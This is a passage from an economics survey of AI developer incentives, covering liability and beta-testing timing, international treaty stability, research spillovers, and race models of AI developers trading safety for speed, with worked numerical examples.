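None of these models covers when to release a product whose dangers the developer doesn't fully understand, a decision AI developers face every few months. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models that decision, beginning with a single developer and two periods.

The developer can release its AI model immediately or spend the first period beta testing it before public release. A safe model earns a profit and gives consumers a surplus, the value they get beyond the price they pay. An unsafe model causes a catastrophe in the period of its release, and the developer pays for only part of the damage. Immediate release reveals for certain whether the model is safe, and the developer can withdraw an unsafe one before the second period. Beta testing never identifies a safe model as unsafe, but it may fail to detect an unsafe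 one.

Let λ be the chance that the model is unsafe, β the chance that testing catches an unsafe model, and *L* the developer's liability, measured in units of one period's profit. If both periods count equally:

- releasing at once earns 2(1 − λ) − λ*L*, because the developer has two periods of profit from a safe model and one catastrophe from an unsafe one;
- testing first earns (1 − λ) − λ(1 − β)*L*, because the developer gives up one period's profit and pays only for dangers that the test missed.

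If testing catches more than half of unsafe models, the developer prefers immediate release when λ is below 1/(1 + β*L*). If it catches fewer, the developer never tests and either releases immediately or not at all.

Suppose a safe model earns $1 billion a period and gives consumers another $1 billion. An unsafe one does $20 billion of damage, of which the developer pays $2 billion. The chance that the model is unsafe is 20 percent, and tests catch 80 percent of unsafe models. These invented figures give the following expected values, in $ billion:

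| | Developer liable for $2 billion | Society | Developer liable for $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 1.20 | −0.80 | −0.40 |
| Test first | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

With $2 billion of liability, the developer releases at once, although society would be $1.6 billion better off if the developer tested first. The developer would release without testing at any risk up to 38 percent, while society would want testing at any risk above 11 percent. Even without pressure from rivals, the developer skips testing because it would lose a period of profit, and most of the harm that testing prevents would fall on others.

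Choi and colleagues show that the developer's timing matches society's exactly when

(external harm ÷ liability) = (consumer surplus ÷ profit).

External harm is the damage the developer doesn't pay for. With $2 billion of liability, the left side is 18 ÷ 2 = 9 and the right side is 1 ÷ 1 = 1, so the developer releases too early. With $10 billion of liability, both sides equal 1, and the developer ranks the two options as society does because it bears half the harm and keeps half the benefit.

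A developer that had to pay for all the damage would be too cautious. Suppose it is liable for the full $20 billion and the risk is only 10 percent. Releasing at once would be worth $1.6 billion to society, and testing first $1.4 billion. But the developer would test first, because it would expect to gain $0.5 billion that way and to lose $0.2 billion by releasing at once. It bears all the harm of an early release but keeps only half the benefit. Buchanan's monopolist has much the same problem, since it already restricts output and a tax on the full damage would restrict it further.

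The right liability may also be impossible to collect. If the catastrophe did $2 trillion of damage instead of $20 billion, the condition would require $1 trillion of liability, and a developer worth $50 billion would ignore nearly all of it because it could not pay. The condition also assumes that the developer and society agree about the risk. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) finds that charging a single developer for the damage it does is not enough when the developer is more optimistic than the regulator.

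### Two developers and a head start

Choi and colleagues then add an identical second developer. If both release in the same period, they split the customers and the resulting profit or liability equally. A developer that releases a safe model first keeps more than half the customers when its rival arrives in the second period. Choi and colleagues give several reasons for this advantage, including data from early users and the trouble of switching companies. Neither developer sees the other's test results, but both see what happens after a release.

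The two models' risks may be correlated, because developers build their systems in similar ways. The next example shows why this matters. Each model has a 50 percent chance of being unsafe, and testing catches every unsafe model. The whole market is worth $1 billion a period to a developer with a safe model, and an unsafe model that served the whole market would cost its developer $1.2 billion. A developer with a head start keeps 80 percent of the customers. Each developer's expected profit over the two periods, in $ million, is:

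| | Identical risks | Independent risks |
|---|---|---|
| Both test first | 250 each | 375 each |
| Only one releases early | 300 for it, 100 for its rival | 350 for it, 300 for its rival |
| Both release early | 200 each | 325 each |

When the risks are identical, each developer makes more by releasing early, whatever the other does. It makes $300 million instead of $250 million if the other tests, and $200 million instead of $100 million if the other also releases early. Both therefore release early and make $200 million each, although each would have made $250 million if both had tested. The tests would have caught every unsafe model, so all the catastrophes in this case are avoidable. Choi and colleagues call this outcome a race to the bottom.

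A head start is valuable only if the rival also turns out to have a safe model, because an unsafe rival never takes customers in the second period. Both models are safe half the time when the risks are identical, but only a quarter of the time when they are independent. Similar technology therefore makes a safe developer more likely to face a competitor later, which gives it more reason to release first.

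With independent risks, a developer that expects its rival to test first will also test first. If it expects its rival to release early, it will release early too, because its payoff is then 325 rather than 300. Either outcome can persist, and fear that the other will release early can be enough to move both developers away from testing. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by "fear of missing out". An agreement to wait would be easy to keep in this case because neither developer would gain by breaking it, whereas with identical risks each would gain.

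A merger would stop the early release in this example. A single owner would expect $500 million from testing first and $400 million from releasing early, so it would test. But the result depends on the $1.2 billion liability. If the liability were $800 million, the single owner would expect $600 million from releasing early and would skip the tests, even though they are perfect.

### When both developers wait

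Competition can also delay release. Suppose now that the risks are identical, the chance of an unsafe model is 60 percent, and testing catches only 70 percent of unsafe models. Profit and liability for the whole market are each $1 billion. The first developer to release gets only 55 percent of the customers, so a head start is worth little.

If both developers release early, each makes $100 million. If only one does, it makes $20 million and its rival makes $180 million, because the rival learns from the first release whether its own model is safe and avoids the catastrophe if it isn't. If both wait and test first, each makes $47 million. Waiting is the better choice whatever the other developer does, so both wait, and each makes $47 million instead of $100 million. The information from a release is a public good, and each developer tries to free-ride on the other's release.

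Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry. They find that it can also arise when the risks are unrelated. A developer may hold back, hoping that its rival's model will fail and leave it the whole market.

They map where each problem can occur when liability equals one period's profit and both periods count equally. In the map, they assume that when two outcomes could persist, the one that is better for the developers prevails. The thresholds below follow from their formulas.

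| Chance that a model is unsafe | Problem that can occur |
|---|---|
| 55 percent | Premature release if the first developer keeps over 61 percent of customers, otherwise too little entry |
| 60 percent | Premature release if it keeps over 75 percent, otherwise too little entry |
| 65 percent | Premature release if it keeps over 93 percent, otherwise too little entry |
| 70 percent | Too little entry |
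| 75 percent | Neither |

Above a risk of about 73 percent, no developer would release early, whether competing or cooperating. At lower risks, the problems in the table appear only for some combinations of test quality and model similarity. Fear of missing out makes premature release possible in many more cases, including some where the table lists too little entry as the only problem. These percentages are high because liability is set so low. A developer that owed nine times its profit would expect to lose money in the first period at any risk above 10 percent.

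Greater similarity usually makes both problems more likely, because it raises the value of a head start and makes a rival's experience more informative to a developer that waits. The effect of better testing is less predictable, because both problems occur mostly when tests are of middling quality.

In the table, a "problem" is a departure from what would maximize the developers' joint profit, not from what would be best for the public. In the waiting example, suppose consumers gain as much from a safe model as the developers do. Early release is then better for society only if the catastrophe costs less than about $2.7 billion. Above that, the developers are right to wait, although they do so for selfish reasons. Choi and colleagues prove more generally that if the harm is large enough and the two periods count equally, society does best when nobody releases early. Competition can delay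 a useful product for too long, but if the product might cause a catastrophe, the delay is more likely to benefit society.

### How far the model reaches

In this model, a merger and an agreement on release dates have the same effect. Both lead the developers to maximise their joint profit, but neither makes them count harm to outsiders. Choi and colleagues therefore propose first setting liability by the monopoly condition, then weakening the incentives to race by reducing head starts and encouraging more varied technology. Where that isn't feasible, they think rules based on risk assessment, such as the European Union's AI Act, may be justified.

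Some of the model's assumptions are doubtful for the most serious risks. It assumes that two developers that release together each serve half the market, so they cause no more expected harm in the first period than one developer serving all of it. That is reasonable for harm that grows with the number of users. But if a single AI system could cause a worldwide catastrophe, two systems with small, independent risks would be nearly twice as dangerous as one, and the model would understate the case for fewer developers. It also can't show whether five developers would behave worse than two, a question studied with models of AI races that vary the number of competitors.

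In Choi and colleagues' model, the only downside of testing is the delay, and developers cannot spend money to make their AI systems safer. They leave safety spending to future research, so their results concern the timing of release and provide little information about safety budgets.

The assumption that developers can withdraw an unsafe model matters most. If they could not, an early release would still reveal the danger, but too late for the developer to avoid further harm, and much of the argument for early experiments would disappear. This is a problem for one policy that Choi and colleagues suggest, public support for open-weight models, because anyone can download such a model's trained parameters and the developer cannot recall the copies. Open-weight models may well still reduce a leading developer's head start by giving customers a cheap alternative.

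## Models of treaties and technology spillovers between countries

A government can tax a polluting fish farm or make an AI developer pay for the damage it causes, but no authority above governments can do the same to a country whose waste drifts abroad, or force it to join a treaty and keep to it. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) asked which treaties could last without an outside enforcer. A self-enforcing agreement is one that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. In *Strategies for the international protection of the environment*, Carraro and Siniscalco (1993) found that such agreements exist but tend to include only some of the countries that negotiate them.

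### Why only three countries cooperate

A simple version of these models has *N* identical countries that share the same pollution. Each unit of abatement is worth *b* to every country, wherever it takes place, and a country that abates *q* units pays (*c*/2)*q*². Countries first decide whether to join a treaty. The members then choose the abatement that is best for them as a group, and each outsider chooses what is best for itself:

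1. An outsider counts only its own benefit, so it abates *b*/*c*.
2. A treaty with *k* members counts the benefit to all of them, so each member abates *k* × *b*/*c*.
3. If every country joined, each would abate *N* × *b*/*c*, which is the optimum.

Suppose *b* and *c* are both $1 billion. An outsider abates 1 unit at a cost of $0.5 billion, and a member of a treaty of *k* abates *k* units at a cost of *k*²/2. A member that leaves therefore saves (*k*² − 1)/2. Its own abatement falls by *k* − 1 units. Each of the other *k* − 1 members also cuts back by one unit, because the treaty no longer counts the leaver's benefit. The leaver loses the value of all that abatement, which is 2(*k* − 1). It stays only if

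(*k*² − 1)/2 ≤ 2(*k* − 1), or *k*² − 4*k* + 3 ≤ 0.

This holds only when *k* is between 1 and 3.

| Members | Saved by leaving, $ billion | Lost by leaving, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 6 |
| 30 | 449.5 | 58 |

At most three countries cooperate, whether three or thirty share the pollution. With three members, each is exactly indifferent between staying and leaving, and the model assumes that it stays. How much the treaty achieves depends heavily on how many countries it leaves out:

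| Countries sharing the pollution | Share of the optimum without a treaty | With a treaty of three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33 percent | 100 percent |
| 5 | 20 percent | 44 percent |
| 10 | 10 percent | 16 percent |
| 30 | 3.3 percent | 4 percent |

The figures without a treaty equal 1/*N*, the concentration index for *N* equal countries, as they did for fish farms that bore all the damage themselves. A treaty raises abatement as much as a merger of its members would, but countries can leave a treaty.

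Having few countries helps in two ways here. Each of three countries bears a third of the harm, so relative to the optimum it does ten times as much on its own as each of thirty would. A treaty among three can close the rest of the gap, while a treaty among thirty barely changes anything. The limit of three members holds for any *b*, so small individual stakes don't fully explain why large groups struggle to agree.

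The model assumes the countries that can reduce the harm are also the only ones that suffer it. Suppose instead that only three countries make a hazardous product, and each would bear 5 percent of the worldwide harm. Without a treaty, each takes 5 percent of the precautions that would be best for the world. All three can sustain a treaty, but it raises the figure only to 15 percent, because they still don't take into account the 85 percent of the harm that falls on everyone else.

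### What can enlarge a treaty

A treaty can be profitable for every country that joins and still be unstable. Carraro and Siniscalco (1997) emphasise this distinction in their review *International Environmental Agreements*. In the thirty-country example, each country would be $420.5 billion better off under full cooperation than under no treaty, but each could gain another $391.5 billion by leaving while the others kept cooperating.

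That calculation depends on what the others do when a member leaves. If they abandoned the treaty, no member would want to leave. Hoel and de Zeeuw (2009), in *Can a focus on breakthrough technologies improve the performance of international environmental agreements?*, describe several models of such reactions. In one, a treaty takes effect only if enough countries join. In another, a country considering leaving expects others to follow until the treaty reaches a size that is stable again. In the example with thirty countries, this foresight makes treaties of 5, 8, 12, 18 and 26 members stable. A country that left the group of 26 would expect it to shrink to 18, and would be worse off. A treaty of 26 would achieve 76 percent of the optimum, compared with 4 percent for a treaty of three. Hoel and de Zeeuw still prefer the pessimistic assumption that the remaining members stay together, which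 they think fits current practice. They also note that foresight may not protect a treaty if countries take time to detect that a member has left.

Countries that deal with each other repeatedly can threaten to stop cooperating with anyone who cheats, but a cheat may not believe the threat. Suppose all thirty countries cooperate and each gains $450 billion a year. A country that cheats gets $870.5 billion for one year, and then $29.5 billion a year if the treaty collapses. It would therefore cooperate as long as it valued next year's money at more than half of this year's. But the other 29 could keep cooperating among themselves, which would give them $421.5 billion each. Carrying out the threat would mean each giving up $392 billion a year, so the cheat has good reason to doubt them. Barrett modelled repeated play, allowing only punishments that countries would not want to renegotiate when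 the time came to impose them. In that model, treaties again achieve little when many countries share the resource.

A less demanding treaty can achieve more abatement. If the thirty countries ask each member for only half the abatement that would be best for the members together, six countries stay, and total abatement rises from 4 percent of the optimum to 4.7 percent. If they ask for a quarter, 14 stay and the total reaches 7.2 percent. Wider membership more than makes up for the lower ambition, although total abatement is still far below the optimum.

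Inequality between countries makes a treaty harder to sustain. Suppose that, as with the fish farms, a country's size determines both its share of the harm and how much it can abate. Inequality then raises the abatement that countries choose separately, as it did for the farms, but a member stays in a treaty only if it makes up at least a third of the treaty's combined size. A country with 40 percent of the world's total cannot keep a country with 10 percent in a treaty, because the small country would have to abate five times as much as it would choose to alone.

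Side payments can solve this problem. If the best possible abatement would be worth $500 million to the whole world, the large country gains $14 million when the small one joins and the small one loses $4 million, so any payment between $4 million and $14 million leaves both better off. Payments can also bring in more countries when all are the same size. With three equal members, a fourth country would lose $1.5 billion by joining, but the other three would gain $7.5 billion together, so they could pay it to join. However, each of the three would then do better by leaving. Carraro and Siniscalco find that transfers can enlarge a treaty, even to include every country, but only with some form of commitment. Finus (2004), in *Modesty pays*, objects that models with transfers neglect free riding over the transfers themselves, since each donor would prefer that another country paid.

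Trade penalties make it more expensive to stay outside a treaty. If each member's tariffs cost every outsider $5 billion a year, an outsider facing twelve members would lose $60 billion a year, which is enough to sustain a treaty of 13 countries and raise abatement to 21 percent of the optimum. Keeping all thirty countries in would require tariffs that cost an outsider $13.5 billion per member. Nordhaus reaches a more optimistic result in his model of climate clubs, which are groups of countries that cut emissions and penalise imports from non-members. In that model, small penalties can support a large, stable coalition, though the penalty needed depends on how much the club requires of its members.

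In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) warns that trade restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy. He recommends splitting the climate problem into separate but linked agreements. Members also need some defence against production moving abroad. The simple model omits this movement because it assumes that outsiders never respond to a treaty. In his slides on climate policy, Barrett (2022) cites an estimate by Aichele and Felbermayr that the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, cut domestic emissions by 7 percent in countries with targets. After allowing for trade, they found at best no effect on worldwide emissions.

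### Research that rivals can copy

Knowledge spills over too, which leaves firms with too little reason to do research. But research helps a firm take sales from its rivals, which gives it a private reason to do more. In *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988) worked out when each effect is larger.

Two firms sell the same product. Each unit of research lowers a firm's own production cost by $1 per unit sold and its rival's by $β, where β is the spillover and lies between 0 and 1. A firm pays (γ/2)*x*² for *x* units of research, so each additional unit costs more than the last. The firms first choose how much research to do, then how much to produce.

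When one firm does more research, it lowers its rival's costs, which helps the rival sell more, but it also becomes a stronger competitor. The net effect on the rival is proportional to 2β − 1, where β is the share of the research benefit that spills over. If β is more than one-half, each firm's research helps its rival, so firms that decide on research together do more of it than firms that decide separately. They do less if β is below one-half, because research then mainly takes profit from the rival.

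The next table uses invented figures to show the size of the difference. The price falls by $1 for every extra unit sold, and γ is 4. Each entry is the amount of research as a percentage of the amount that would be best for firms and consumers together.

| Spillover | Separate firms | Joint research, separate sales | Joint research and sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 62 percent | 40 percent | 45 percent |
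| 0.5 | 37 percent | 37 percent | 42 percent |
| 0.8 | 20 percent | 32 percent | 37 percent |

When spillovers are high, firms that set both research and output together do the most research, because they no longer compete away the gains. But they also restrict output. At a spillover of 0.8, they sell 17 percent less than firms that don't cooperate, while firms that cooperate only on research sell 7 percent more. Joint research is therefore better for consumers than a merger in this example. When d'Aspremont and Jacquemin wrote, American and European competition rules already let rivals share the costs and results of research.

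d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's 1990 erratum corrects their original article's ranking for small spillovers. When the spillover β is 0.4 or less, separate firms do at least as much research as firms that cooperate fully, and more than firms that cooperate only on research. According to the erratum, general research done before anyone has a product in mind spills over more than applied development, and a joint laboratory can raise the spillover between its members to 1. This favours cooperation on basic methods over cooperation on finished products.

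### Investors who own shares in rivals

Firms can also take each other's profits into account without merging or signing an agreement, if the same investors own shares in both. Institutions such as pension and mutual funds owned 7 to 8 percent of the American stock market in 1950 and nearly 70 percent by 2010. López and Vives (2019), in *Overlapping Ownership, R&D Spillovers, and Antitrust Policy*, model a manager who values each dollar of a rival's profit at λ dollars. The firms act independently when λ is 0 and like a cartel when it is 1.

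A higher λ makes firms produce less, because extra sales by one firm lower the price that others receive. It also gives them more reason to do research that helps their rivals. But research is worth less to a firm that sells less, so research could rise or fall overall. In López and Vives' main model with *n* firms and a linear demand curve, research rises with λ only if the spillover exceeds 1/(1 + *n*), which is one-third for two firms and one-sixth for five. These thresholds are below one-half partly because firms in this model choose research and output at the same time, so they can't use research to discourage a rival's later production.

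More research does not necessarily benefit consumers. In one of López and Vives' simulations with six firms, some overlapping ownership raises the combined gains of firms and consumers once the spillover exceeds 0.4, but consumers gain only above 0.91, when costs fall enough to outweigh the loss of competition. In another simulation, overlapping ownership is never desirable with fewer than five firms. The case for it therefore tends to be weakest in very concentrated markets.

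Estimates of real spillovers suggest that this intermediate range matters. López and Vives cite a study of American firms by Bloom and colleagues that puts the average spillover between 0.4 and 0.5, with large differences across industries. The study also finds that the social return on research is at least twice the return to the firm that does it. The evidence on common ownership is mixed. One study that López and Vives review finds that firms with common owners get more patents per research dollar, while another finds that these firms invest too little.

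### Safety research and harm to outsiders

AI safety research can produce knowledge spillovers of the kind these models describe. Suppose a new testing method costs $6 million to develop and would save each of two AI developers $4 million by preventing faults that drive customers away. Either could copy the method if the other developed it, but neither would develop it alone because it costs more than it would save them individually. Together they would save $8 million, so they would be willing to share the cost.

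Suppose instead that the method would save each developer only $2 million but would prevent $50 million of harm to outsiders. The developers' combined gain is now $4 million, so they would not pay for the method even if they ran a joint laboratory, merged or were both owned by one investor. If that investor also owned businesses that an accident would damage, it would count some of the harm to them, but López and Vives' model covers only one industry.

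Joint decisions could reduce safety work. Developers that invest in safety mainly to win customers from each other could agree to spend less, as firms with low spillovers do in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model. This is a reason to encourage sharing of general testing methods and to be more suspicious of agreements on how much each company spends on safety.

Free riding on safety research is also less damaging than free riding on precautions, because a developer that waits for its rival to invent a test will still use the test if it is useful and cheap, while one that counts on its rival to be careful may be careless itself.

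Governments could hold a treaty together by sharing research only with members. According to Hoel and de Zeeuw, Carraro and Siniscalco found that linking an environmental treaty to a research agreement enlarges the stable group when knowledge flows more freely among members. In the earlier example, research worth $7.5 billion a year to each member would keep six countries in the treaty. Withholding research from non-members seems better suited to commercially valuable technology than to safety methods, because a country denied a useful safety method may be more likely to cause an accident that also harms members.

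### Treaties on technology

Barrett (2006), in *Climate Treaties and "Breakthrough" Technologies*, concluded that agreeing to develop a technology that makes cutting emissions cheap generally works no better than agreeing to cut emissions directly. As Hoel and de Zeeuw explain his reasoning, a country will adopt a clean technology out of self-interest only if adoption costs less than the country's own benefit from it. If adoption costs more, it is a contribution to a public good, just as cutting emissions is, and each country would prefer that others did it.

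Hoel and de Zeeuw themselves reach a more hopeful result by letting research reduce the cost of adoption. In their example, twenty countries each gain 1 whenever any country adopts a new technology. If they spend a total of *M* on research, adoption costs each country 225/*M*. Without a treaty, countries may still spend 225 between them, just enough to lower the cost of adoption to 1, so that every country is willing to adopt. The best outcome, which is cheaper overall, would be for countries to spend only 67 on research and all agree to adopt at a cost of about 3.4 each.

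| Arrangement | Total research | Countries adopting | Gain per member | Gain per outsider | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All contribute without a treaty | 225 | 20 | 7.75 | – | 7.75 |
| Treaty of ten | 47 | 10 | 0.51 | 10 | 5.26 |
| Treaty of sixteen | 60 | 16 | 8.50 | 16 | 10.00 |
| Full cooperation | 67 | 20 | 13.29 | – | 13.29 |

The treaty of sixteen is stable because the other fifteen members would dissolve it if one left, since keeping it would gain them only 7.25 each. The country that left would then get 7.75, the payoff without a treaty, instead of 8.50.

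This is much better than three cooperating countries out of thirty, but it depends on what countries expect to happen if the treaty dissolves. Without a treaty, countries could also end up doing no research because no other country does any. If they expected that outcome, the largest stable treaty would have only ten members, who would gain almost nothing. The model also assumes that members adopt the technology as promised. Once the research is finished, each member of the treaty of sixteen would rather not pay 3.75 to adopt a technology that brings it a benefit of only 1.

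Barrett's main exception concerns technologies that become more valuable as more countries use them. Suppose thirty countries could each switch their ships to a cleaner fuel at a cost of $10 billion. Each country gains $1 billion from its own switch, plus $0.5 billion for every other country that switches, because its ships can refuel in more ports. A country that switches alone has a net loss of $9 billion. If 19 others have already switched, it has a net gain of $0.5 billion, so it switches too, as do the remaining countries. Once the group is large enough, no member wants to leave, so the treaty is self-enforcing. Governments could reach that point by agreeing that the treaty takes effect only when twenty countries have ratified it.

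*Expectation-Driven Climate Treaties with Breakthrough Technologies* (Narita and Wagner) shows that the same feature that makes full cooperation self-enforcing also makes countries less certain about what others will do. If no country has switched to the new technology, none wants to go first. For some technologies, whether countries adopt depends entirely on what they expect others to do.

*Climate Treaties and Backstop Technologies* examines a treaty whose members can cut emissions in ordinary ways and also use machines to remove carbon dioxide from the air at a high but constant cost. When countries prefer a treaty that keeps costs as low as possible, they cooperate significantly more on ordinary cuts if these machines are available.

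A common standard for testing AI models might spread in the same way as the ship fuel standard. A developer that passed a test recognised in twenty countries could sell in all of them without repeating it, so each new country that accepted the test would make it more valuable to the others. Governments would therefore have a reason to adopt the same test, but the test might not be strict. A lax standard that every country recognised would be just as convenient for developers and just as hard for any one country to abandon.

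## Models of racing AI developers

Being first matters much more to AI developers than to countries cutting emissions, because developers expect the first company with a very powerful system to win most of the customers. A developer in such a race has two reasons to go too fast. The first is the contest effect: speed takes a prize away from rivals, which benefits the developer but not the industry as a whole. The second is the hazard externality: the developer ignores the part of the catastrophe risk that falls on others. A merger can weaken both, but a policy that removes one may leave the other in place.

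### Winning by cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a short model that later work on AI races still cites. Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' systems do no harm.

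A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e* to the team, where *e* is its enmity towards rivals. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The number μ sets how much skill matters compared with recklessness. A team that drops all its precautions gains an advantage equal to the whole skill gap between the best and worst possible teams when μ is 1, but only a tenth of that gap when μ is 10.

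Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Each team chooses its safety level *s* as follows:

1. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ.
2. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more than losing to an equally careful rival, because both would succeed with probability *s* and the team prefers its own success by *e*.
3. If the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in *n*, the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε. The expected cost is ε/*n*.
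4. The gain and the cost balance when *s* = μ/(*en*). If that is more than 1, the team takes full precautions.

The chance of a disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(*en*). More teams raise it because a team with many rivals seldom wins, so it seldom suffers from its own carelessness. Enmity and the number of teams appear only as a product, so halving the enmity reduces the risk as much as halving the number of teams. Teams that don't care who wins take full precautions, however many teams there are.

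The next table gives the percentage chance of a disaster for teams with an enmity of 1, calculated with the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| What each team knows | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 10 | Five teams, μ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Only its own | 67 | 83 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Everybody's | 67 | 83 | 10 | 22 |

Extra teams reduce the danger only when each team knows just its own capability and capability strongly affects who wins. In that case, only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

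If every team's capability is public, the leader takes more precautions the further it is ahead of the runner-up, and takes full precautions when its lead is large enough. Adding teams shrinks the average lead, from 3.3 with two teams to 1.7 with five when μ is 10. Frontier developers publish test results and sell their models to the public, so their situation is probably closer to this case than to the others.

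The teams are never safer with information than with none. This result surprised Armstrong and colleagues, and it conflicts with some later findings. It depends on the assumption that each team chooses its safety level once and cannot respond to the others.

### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

The only drawback of safety for the teams in this model is that it slows them down. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models firms that each divide a limited budget of resources between speed and safety. The firms are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Spending more of the budget on safety lowers the risk of "doom" but delays a firm's arrival at AGI and reduces its chance of getting there first.

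Dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms puts a larger share of it into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. In the University of Chicago Harris School of Public Policy's account of the paper (2026), Dziuda says this happens as firms try to outpace one another. Each firm's small chance of winning probably matters too, as it did for the teams, because a firm that is unlikely to win is also unlikely to benefit from making its own system safe.

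This result is about dividing the industry's existing resources. A newcomer that brings its own money and chips adds both a rival and more resources.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a critical number of firms below which a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI. Above it, firms keep racing even though each expects to lose by succeeding. An invented example shows how that can be rational. A firm that builds safe AGI gains $100 billion, and a catastrophe costs every firm $200 billion, whoever causes it. If the risk of catastrophe is 32 percent with three firms and 36 percent with four, a firm that achieves AGI expects to gain $4 billion with three firms and to lose $8 billion with four. With four firms, however, it expects to lose $72 billion if a rival achieves AGI instead, so it still has reason to race.

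- With three firms, achieving AGI is worth 0.68 × 100 − 0.32 × 200, a gain of $4 billion.
- With four firms, it is worth 0.64 × 100 − 0.36 × 200, a loss of $8 billion.

Each of the four firms would now prefer that nobody built AGI. But a firm expects to lose $72 billion if a rival wins the race, $64 billion more than if it wins itself. A firm that dropped out alone would expect to lose $64 billion, because the other three would carry on. If it stayed, it would keep a one-in-four chance of winning and expect to lose $56 billion. Bueno de Mesquita says in the Harris School's account that results like these could explain why company leaders call for regulation while investing billions in the race. A rule that binds everyone would free each firm from the need to keep up.

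Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but it lowers the risk when there are fewer firms than the critical number and raises it when there are more. With few firms, each can put more into safety as well as speed. A likely reason for the higher risk with many firms is that a faster race brings forward an event that every firm expects to lose from, and a single firm can respond only by trying harder to win.

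Restricting chips could therefore backfire in a concentrated industry and help in a fragmented one. A regulator would need to know which kind of industry it was dealing with. That depends on how large the firms believe the prize and the danger to be, and those beliefs are hard to observe. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a government project that puts safety first could encourage private firms to be more careful.

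### Cheaper computing power

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study what happens when the price of computing power changes. In their model, developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance improves a developer's odds of winning, but it can also make the system harder to make safe. The more it adds to this difficulty, the higher the "safety tax".

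The result depends on three numbers. α measures how quickly safety improves with the computing power spent on it, β measures the same for performance, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. For identical developers, a higher price makes a disaster less likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β.

Suppose α and β are both one-half. Quadrupling computing power then doubles performance, and would also double the odds of avoiding a disaster if performance stayed the same. Suppose also that the odds start at 4 to 1, an 80 percent chance of safety, and that developers quadruple both kinds of spending.

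| Safety tax (θ) | New odds of avoiding a disaster | Chance of safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.7 to 1 | 85 percent |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 80 percent |
| 2 | 2 to 1 | 67 percent |

Cheap computing power therefore improves safety when the tax is low and reduces it when the tax is high. There is much less evidence on how safety improves with computing power than on how performance does, so nobody can be confident which row applies.

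A government could also subsidise a single developer. Jensen and colleagues solved their model numerically and found that a small subsidy can increase the danger, because it mainly makes the race faster. But in the model, a large enough subsidy makes a disaster as unlikely as the government wants, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can shift its attention from performance to safety. This result requires making computing power so cheap that safety costs the winner almost nothing, which is much more than an ordinary subsidy would do.

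When the safety tax is high, helping a weaker developer catch up tends to make both developers cut corners on safety. A government would usually do better to subsidise the more productive one. Subsidising a developer because it takes safety more seriously works only if it is much more safety-conscious than the other. Jensen and colleagues find that helping one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious often makes a disaster more likely.

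### The value of a month

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much of the excess speed comes from the contest effect and how much from the hazard externality. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the baseline, three developers divide their computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Safety research always gets 5 percent, and each developer chooses a fixed share for capability research.

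At a research share of 50 percent, the period takes 18 months. Halving the share lengthens it only to about 22 months, because each developer's computing power doubles every six months. The danger rises with capability and with the pace of progress, and falls as safety knowledge builds up. A slower developer reaches each level of capability knowing more about safety, but it also spends more months at that level. In Gan's baseline, the extra knowledge outweighs the extra time, so delay reduces the risk.

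A catastrophe at any developer destroys the future value of all of them. If none happens, each developer keeps a business worth *B*, and one of them also wins a prize worth Π. The parameter κ measures how much arriving earlier improves a developer's odds of winning. At Gan's value of 0.075, a one-year lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5.

*V* is the value of a month, the amount by which one more month of development reduces the total hazard. If *V* is 1 percent, a month's delay raises the chance of survival by about a hundredth of its previous value. Suppose one of *N* developers speeds up enough to arrive a month earlier:

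1. Each developer's project carries 1/*N* of the industry's hazard, so the total hazard rises by *V*/*N*.
2. The developer gains *r*, the monthly discount rate, because it receives its money a month sooner.
3. Its chance of winning was 1/*N*, and a month's lead raises it by κ × (1/*N*) × (1 − 1/*N*). Multiplying by the prize and dividing by everything the developer expects to own gives a gain of κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*, where π is the prize's share of the industry's total value.
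4. The developer stops speeding up when the cost equals the gain, so *V*/*N* = *r* + κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*. Multiplying by *N* gives

*V* = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

Under a common rule, a single limit that binds every developer, they would all arrive a month earlier. The hazard would rise by the full *V*, and no developer's odds of winning would change. The rule that maximises their joint value therefore satisfies *V* = *r*.

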